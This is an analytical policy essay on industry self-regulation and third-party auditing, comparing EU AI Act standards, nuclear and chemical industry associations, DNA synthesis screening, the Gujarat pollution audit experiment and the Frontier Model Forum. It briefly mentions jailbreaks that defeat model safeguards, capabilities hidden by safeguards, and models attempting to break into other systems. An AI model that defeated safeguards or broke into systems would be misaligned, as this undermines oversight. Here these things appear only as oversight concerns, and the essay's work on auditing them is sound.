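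The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, largely because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a manager who considers only risk to the organisation could decide to keep a hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants if it saves more on recruitment than lawsuits are likely to cost. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts regardless of those savings.

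EN 18286 corrects the aim, but it too sets requirements for the organisation, because Article 17 calls for them. Limits on a system's behaviour would have to come from other standards, such as those on accuracy and robustness, and even these may concentrate on procedure. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that completes every step a standard prescribes for finding and reducing bias in training data, but whose system could still discriminate.

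### What would show capture

Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, also requires intent and a repeated effect on the rules, so industry's presence on the committee isn't enough to prove it. The Commission argues that industry should be central to the work because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. A committee without them might write tests that nobody could run.

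Better evidence would come from comparing each draft with the comments that companies submitted on it. A researcher could look for places where "shall" became "should", since only firm requirements can support a presumption of conformity. Other warning signs would be a fixed threshold replaced by one the provider chooses, or a definition of risk that lets profit offset harm. Any one of these changes might have a good engineering reason, but the case for capture would be strong if changes repeatedly weakened the standard at the request of the same companies and over the objections of other members.

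Two disputes partly show how this has worked so far. An expert active in both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21 said there was a "big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also JTC 21's editor for the topic. JTC 21 instead agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. A similar dispute arose over ISO's definition of risk. The same expert said nobody on the ISO/IEC committee had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21.

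If this account is right, companies tried to shape the rules and failed on two important points. They seem to have failed because there was a law to compare the drafts with, since the objection in both cases was that the ISO text did not match the Act. The account comes mostly from one anonymous source, though the Commission has confirmed that it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and why. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed EN 18286 for strengthening consumer safeguards. ANEC's experts had worked on the standard from the start, so it was partly praising its own work, but a consumer group would have little reason to welcome a text that industry had emptied of content.

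Outsiders cannot make the full comparison because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations that take part, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked the Commission to make experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents public and have consultants name their clients, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

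The Commission resisted, arguing that its expert groups' requirement that members declare no conflict of interest would shut out every company that provides AI if applied to standard-setting. That justifies admitting people with conflicts, but not hiding who employs them. The Commission also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that draft standards are not yet part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public than they had for other standards, citing the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

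The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so the finding does not settle whether companies skewed the drafts. Publishing the comments and the names of the commenters' employers would let others investigate that.

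### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at the global level. None offered proof, and simpler explanations are that standards bodies had never before written harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights and that very few people do the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed it and at most five did the writing.

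In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures aimed at making the main standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked a small group of "already-active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the national members can skip the formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version of the standard.

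The last of these changes is the most open to objection. When the Commission defended the process to the Ombudsman four months later, it said that any stakeholder could comment on a draft during the public enquiry. On the fast route, a consumer group could point out a serious gap and the standard could still be published unchanged, gaining legal effect once the Commission cites it. Limiting the drafting group to people who are already active also favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly. CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that they consulted the consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups, and that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry. They had to weigh these drawbacks against the risk that companies would face legal duties with no agreed way to meet them.

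EU lawmakers reduced that risk by postponing the duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the new deadline for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2026.

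Providers of stand-alone systems have almost 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the date when Article 17 binds them. They will have less time to adapt to the standards that follow. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC described EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set of standards that would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Each further standard needs its own assessment and citation before it carries a presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps if the standards come too late, but guidance would not give companies that presumption.

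## Industry associations that discipline their own members

Europe's standards bodies write standards to support a law that carries penalties. An industry association usually has no such law to back its code and can threaten members with little beyond expulsion. Two American industries still tried to police themselves, each after a disaster that turned the public against the whole industry. Nuclear operators began after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, and chemical makers began after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The nuclear program has mostly earned its good reputation, but the chemical program did little to reduce pollution in its first decade and may have made it worse.

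### Nuclear power: inspectors from other plants

The utilities that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, told its early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, so each company's future depended on the worst operator.

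About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities. The inspectors watch operators and maintenance crews at work, list the problems they find and give the plant an overall grade. Managers must respond with a plan to fix the problems. In the years Rees studied, the public never saw the grades, but INPO's president showed them, plant by plant, to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting. Executives with poor grades therefore had to face peers whose plants they were putting at risk.

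Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits this involvement of chief executives, together with harsh but private reviews, and plays down federal authority and penalties. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority mattered a good deal. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pressure from colleagues worked once the plant was already losing money. INPO bluntly told the utility's leaders that management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left.

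Insurance gives INPO another source of leverage over its members. The utilities own a mutual insurer that bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. Jack Devanney, a nuclear advocate who thinks far less of the NRC than of INPO, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC requires operators to carry property insurance, so expulsion from INPO could leave a utility unable to run its plant.

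Devanney also credits the Price-Anderson Act with INPO's creation. The law requires every reactor operator to contribute when the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. These contributions, which the NRC calls retrospective premiums, can now exceed $150 million per reactor. In 1979 the limit was $5 million, which a large utility could have survived. Fear that the government would close the industry better explains why INPO's founders acted so quickly.

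INPO's inspectors seem to have stayed strict because its board members were afraid of what could happen at one another's plants. Its structure otherwise makes it look easy to capture. The board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, so the inspected companies oversaw their inspector. INPO also works closely with the regulator, and the two jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), a safety report for other governments to review. The NRC can read INPO's findings, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold from the public any reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily.

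The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is mostly indirect. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident, and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010. Running time measures reliability more than safety, and it rose for other reasons too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and mergers among reactor owners to a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance. INPO's Jeff Place, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

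### Chemicals: members who graded themselves

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which sent no inspectors and is not known to have expelled anyone for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. Because larger plants emit more, they compared each plant's emissions with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. Companies in Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable non-members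 and then improved more slowly.

That result may arise because the kind of company that joins finds pollution harder to cut, whatever the programme does. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics of the companies that joined. Across more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of progress. These methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, but the two studies' results agree in direction, and neither supports the claim that the codes reduced pollution.

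In a companion study from the same year, however, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The codes seem to have helped companies do what was already in their interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and puts the whole industry on the news, while a little extra pollution saves the company money and rarely attracts attention.

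In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems, too late for either pollution study to measure the effect. Certification addresses the complaint that members were assessing themselves, but it covers a company's procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and doesn't require any particular cut in emissions.

### Why one worked better

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
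|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visiting teams, including staff from other utilities | Self-assessment |
| Who learned of a poor result | Other chief executives and the regulator | The association |
| Sanction | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, possible loss of cover | Expulsion, which the association is not known to have used |
| Shared liability | Contributions to accident damages | None across the industry |
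| Free-riding | Difficult, because every operator belonged and INPO inspected them all | Easy for members and outsiders alike |
| Public backstop | A regulator that could shut a plant | Environmental law, which did not enforce the codes |

Comparing two industries that differ in this many ways cannot show which difference mattered. Inspection is my leading candidate, but only because nothing else on INPO's side of the table would work without it. For example, an insurer cannot charge more for a poor grade if nobody gives grades.

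The table also leaves out competition. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, and they lost nothing by helping a utility in another state. Chemical companies competed on price. AI developers are much closer to the chemical companies in this respect.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists all six as members, but not Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese companies behind the strongest downloadable models.

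Like INPO, the Forum is funded by its members' fees and answers to a board of their representatives, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* says applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and publicly acknowledge the risks. The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as model testing, but its members write their own safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most of the industry's risk management remains voluntary.

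The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement to share information, which its members signed in March 2025. It covers three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon

A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security. It can repair the same flaw in its own model, for example, but cannot use the information to build a better product.

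The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum does not say how many warnings members shared, who sent them or how quickly anyone acted on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member is learning from others' mistakes while reporting few of its own.

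The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement mention no inspections, grades or penalties. Expulsion would also be an awkward punishment, because it would cut a careless developer off from warnings that might make its models safer. The developer would lose little else, since no insurer, customer or regulator is known to require membership.

The Forum's defenders can reply that companies will not be candid with an organisation that punishes them. The Forum's issue brief argues that participants quickly share less if they fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or giving competitors an advantage. INPO's secrecy supports that argument. The Forum has also had to design its exchanges to comply with antitrust law, which limits how competitors may act together. But INPO's members accept inspections in exchange for confidentiality, and the NRC can read the results, while the Forum is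 still exploring what to share with governments.

### The charge that voluntary safety work steers regulation

Some critics think voluntary safety work can do harm even when it is technically sound. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use protective technologies to weaken regulation. A company can avoid an existing law, for example by processing data in a form that law does not cover, or it can influence a future one. If a company develops the tests for dangerous capabilities, lawmakers may start to treat it as the authority on safety and accept its voluntary promises in place of legal duties.

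Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The example is mixed because Amodei later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, or that every company that uses them has a hidden motive. This makes their argument fairer but harder to test, since the same safety evaluation could both protect the public and help its author resist a law.

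The Forum's issue brief shows how hard the distinction is to draw. The Forum says it does not lobby, yet the brief recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that would have to report them. Near misses would be left mainly to voluntary sharing. A regulator that receives too many trivial reports could well overlook a serious one. But compulsory reporting does not have to end voluntary cooperation. Nuclear plants must report many events that harmed nobody to the NRC, and they still share information through INPO.

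California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Defenders of voluntary work can point out that a practice the companies began themselves became a legal duty, though critics can answer that the companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain. Settling the matter would take evidence of what lawmakers would have required without the voluntary frameworks. Rost (2026) does not attempt this in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, but he compares six ways of governing AI and judges the laboratories' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. He made the ratings alone and presents his broader conclusions as hypotheses.

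### A stronger association, without a regulator behind it

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to go further and launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported the plan. The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies have not said how it would punish violations.

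FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. US law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments that the government obtained instead. Without a law requiring membership, a developer could leave the new authority as soon as it received an unfavorable decision.

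Critics disagree about the main danger. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws on the history of finance to argue that such bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries more about what the authority might do to competitors, and accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but a body designed by three companies could easily set rules that suit them. Steele's objection is more serious if the body has no power to punish, while Gomez's becomes harder to dismiss if customers or governments start to require its approval.

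### DNA suppliers: good coverage and an open back door

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is an association of companies that make DNA to order. Its members can refuse dangerous orders, so the consortium combines an association's discipline with control over a chokepoint. Most customers are legitimate researchers, but a malicious one could try to obtain part of a dangerous virus or a gene for a toxin. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that a *Guardian* reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. Five companies founded the consortium in 2009 and agreed to check orders and the people who placed them.

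Before joining, applicants must show that they can screen orders. EBRC notes that the consortium did not require retesting, so a company could pass once, let its checks deteriorate and keep its membership. INPO makes repeated visits to catch that kind of decline.

The consortium's market coverage is high but uncertain. The trade magazine GEN reported at the launch that the five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* also puts the members' share of the industry at roughly 80 per cent, although the consortium had grown since its launch; EBRC counted 23 members in 2022. The two figures may measure different things, or the market may have grown as fast as the membership. Either way, a customer whom a member turns away can try a company outside the consortium.

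AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that software for screening DNA orders missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and most improved their products. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins that the researchers considered most likely to remain harmful. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study cannot show how many would have worked.

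The repair shows what private cooperation can do. Researchers found a weakness, and a small number of software makers fixed it while the details stayed confidential. But an update protects only the suppliers that install it, and does nothing for companies that don't screen at all.

Such a company also saves the cost of screening and can offer faster service to customers who dislike being questioned. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues for uniform screening standards and notes that many major suppliers still screen by choice. A legal duty to screen would remove the advantage of refusing, but only in the country that imposed it. Suppliers elsewhere could still take the orders unless their own governments adopted the same rule or customs officers stopped the parcels.

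## Auditors, certifiers and insurers

INPO's inspectors worked for the whole nuclear industry, and every utility had a reason to want the others inspected strictly. A commercial auditor usually works for the company it inspects, which chooses and pays it and can replace it the next year. Economists measured the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in India and found that it produced mostly worthless reports. Six large AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors on much the same terms.

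### What an AI auditor can look at

An auditor can examine a developer's documents, its controls or the behaviour of its models. Documents, such as a safety framework or the minutes of a decision to release a model, show what the company planned, and an auditor needs little more than a confidentiality agreement to read them. Checking controls means finding out whether staff follow the plan. The auditor interviews engineers, samples access logs and asks what happened after the last alarm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is based on documents and controls.

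Testing behaviour requires access to the model itself. An auditor who can only type prompts into the finished product may find some dangerous answers but could easily miss rare ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that a rigorous audit also needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights, an auditor can search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or briefly retrain the model to reveal abilities that the safeguards hide. Developers guard their weights because anyone who copied them could run the model, but they could let auditors work on the company's own machines.

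*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that some laws say who may act as an auditor, but that there is no consensus on how to carry out an audit. Ojewale et al. (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 435 auditing tools. They found plenty of tools for evaluating a system, but these often did little to help auditors hold anyone accountable for the results.

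Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove a violation, and the city can't easily tell which employers are breaking the law.

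Even a competent auditor with full access has a reason to be lenient with a client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to other industries where companies compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and where confidentiality agreements let companies choose which findings to publish. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, classes audits by contracted vendors as "second-party", a definition that covers much of what companies call third-party auditing.

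### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a scheme under which the plants most likely to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board.

The scheme had safeguards against auditors' conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the limits.

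These safeguards failed, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) show in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Plants shopped around for cheap audits and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

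The board knew that the reports were unreliable and asked the researchers for help in reforming the scheme. The researchers tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants in the existing scheme and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, so the plant had no control over the money.
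- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within days. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which visits they would cover.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

Back-checks at plants in the old scheme found that 59 per cent broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors had reported only 7 per cent. The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of the plants just under the limit, although only 19 per cent were actually there, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit reports falsely showed a plant as compliant.

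The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both schemes in the same period reported more accurately when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued under the new scheme. Its auditors reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particulate limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent there.

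Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants in the old scheme, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved closure for plants far over the limit. The board had used its powers in the year before the experiment, when it had water or electricity temporarily cut off at almost 10 per cent of plants.

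The same team also tested more frequent inspections. Retired board staff raised the number of government visits from about two a year to four at a random half of the plants in a larger sample. They cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the team's 2018 paper, attributes this to the extra visits going to plants at random, when the board's own inspectors were already visiting the plants they suspected most.

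The audit experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every auditor in the new scheme got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and a fee almost twice the going rate. The scheme also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports. Still, this is unusually strong evidence for a question about private enforcement, and it convinced the board to change its policy. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and neither the plants nor officials can influence the choice.

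### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies produced results similar to Gujarat's, without the low fees and weak institutions that might explain the results there. These agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and until about 1970 investors paid for the grades. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's while only Moody's was charging issuers. When Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its grades rose to match those of Moody's.

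By the 2000s banks were bundling home loans into securities. They needed top ratings to sell these securities because many investors could hold only highly rated debt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those it rated triple-A in 2006.

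The conflict of interest explains only part of this. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another, so no agency had much reason to look for the flaw.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to many of these securities, much as Gujarat now assigns auditors. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers went on choosing and paying their raters.

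### The White House Accord

The main commitment to outside audits of AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

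Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by the model to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
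3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

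Deadlines followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check.

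Professional auditors have criticised the accord. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it leaves out the worst risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

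Both firms would profit from rules that favour established auditors, but their concern has some basis, because cheap audits did drive out good ones in Gujarat. However, Gujarat's original scheme already set minimum qualifications and limited how long an auditor could keep a client, and those rules did not produce honest reports. Desai's proposal for outside review of auditors' work is closer to the back-checks. She does not propose that someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, a change that would make firms like hers lose control over their client relationships.

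| | Gujarat, old scheme | Gujarat, new scheme | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Checks on the auditor's work | Few in practice | A random 20 per cent of readings | None specified |
| Who must receive the report | The regulator | The regulator | A committee of the developer's board |
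| Penalty for a bad result | Up to closure | Up to closure | None specified |

On this comparison, the accord is weaker than even the failed Gujarat scheme, because that scheme at least sent the reports to a regulator that could punish violators. AI developers have some reasons to be more careful than a textile mill. Customers and investors watch them closely, and a company that promised an audit and misrepresented the result could be sued for deception. These pressures don't help if the audit is lenient and nobody outside the company finds out.

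The six companies could copy much of the Gujarat design without a new law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body pick auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where both teams took readings with the same instruments and procedures. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model because one tried harder to defeat its safeguards. Both teams would need to test the same version, with the same access and an agreed procedure. There may also be too few qualified firms for random selection to make much difference, at least at first.

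### Private regulators with a licence

Some proposals would go further and let private organisations set the rules as well as check them, under a government licence. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark call their version "regulatory markets". The government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the target. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

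In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models. If the government found that the body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and developers certified by that body would lose their protection.

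California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have put a similar bargain into law. The state's attorney general would have licensed the private regulators, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A committee held the bill back that year. Fathom, the policy group that sponsored it, also pitched the idea to the federal government. California lawmakers then passed SB 53, which has no such bargain. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

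The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues against these schemes in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. A private regulator can withhold its certificate, but under a voluntary scheme it cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The threat of lawsuits is supposed to persuade developers to join, but some believe that their next model will transform the world and make them enormously rich, and a lawsuit several years later may not worry them much. Leicht also fears that governments would stop building their own expertise and so be unable to step in when they have to.

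Competition between regulators also risks the leniency seen in Gujarat and the mortgage market, and here the rewards for a favourable report would include legal protection.

Supporters can reply that the licence changes the incentives. A rating agency that lost one bank's business could keep its other clients, but a private regulator that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once. Under Ball's design the clients would suffer too, so they would have a reason to avoid a regulator known for ignoring violations. And a public agency might struggle to hire people who understand the models and can keep up as they change.

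That reply depends on the government noticing when a regulator is lenient. Gujarat could strike off dishonest auditors too, but it rarely had the evidence. Hadfield and Clark propose judging regulators by results, which would work well for frequent harms such as car accidents but badly for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record until one happened. For those risks, the government would need its own experts to repeat some of the private regulators' tests, which would take much of the capacity that the scheme was meant to save.

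### Insurers

Insurers have a reason to be strict that auditors lack, because they lose money when they misjudge a client. They can enforce a standard by charging careful companies less, requiring certain controls as a condition of cover, or refusing to cover some risks. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, for example, bases premiums partly on INPO's grades.

Insurers have their own use for honest audits, which help them tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million claim, and that better controls would halve that chance. The expected cost of claims would fall from $1 million a year to $500,000. An insurer that can verify the controls can pass the saving on, so the developer gains if the controls cost less than the saving. An insurer that cannot tell which developers are careful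 has to charge them all the same price. With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, that price is $750,000 before overheads, and a developer that improves its controls gets no discount.

Most insurers have little data on AI losses, so many have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Insurers also fear that one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, because their business depends on most customers not making a claim in the same year.

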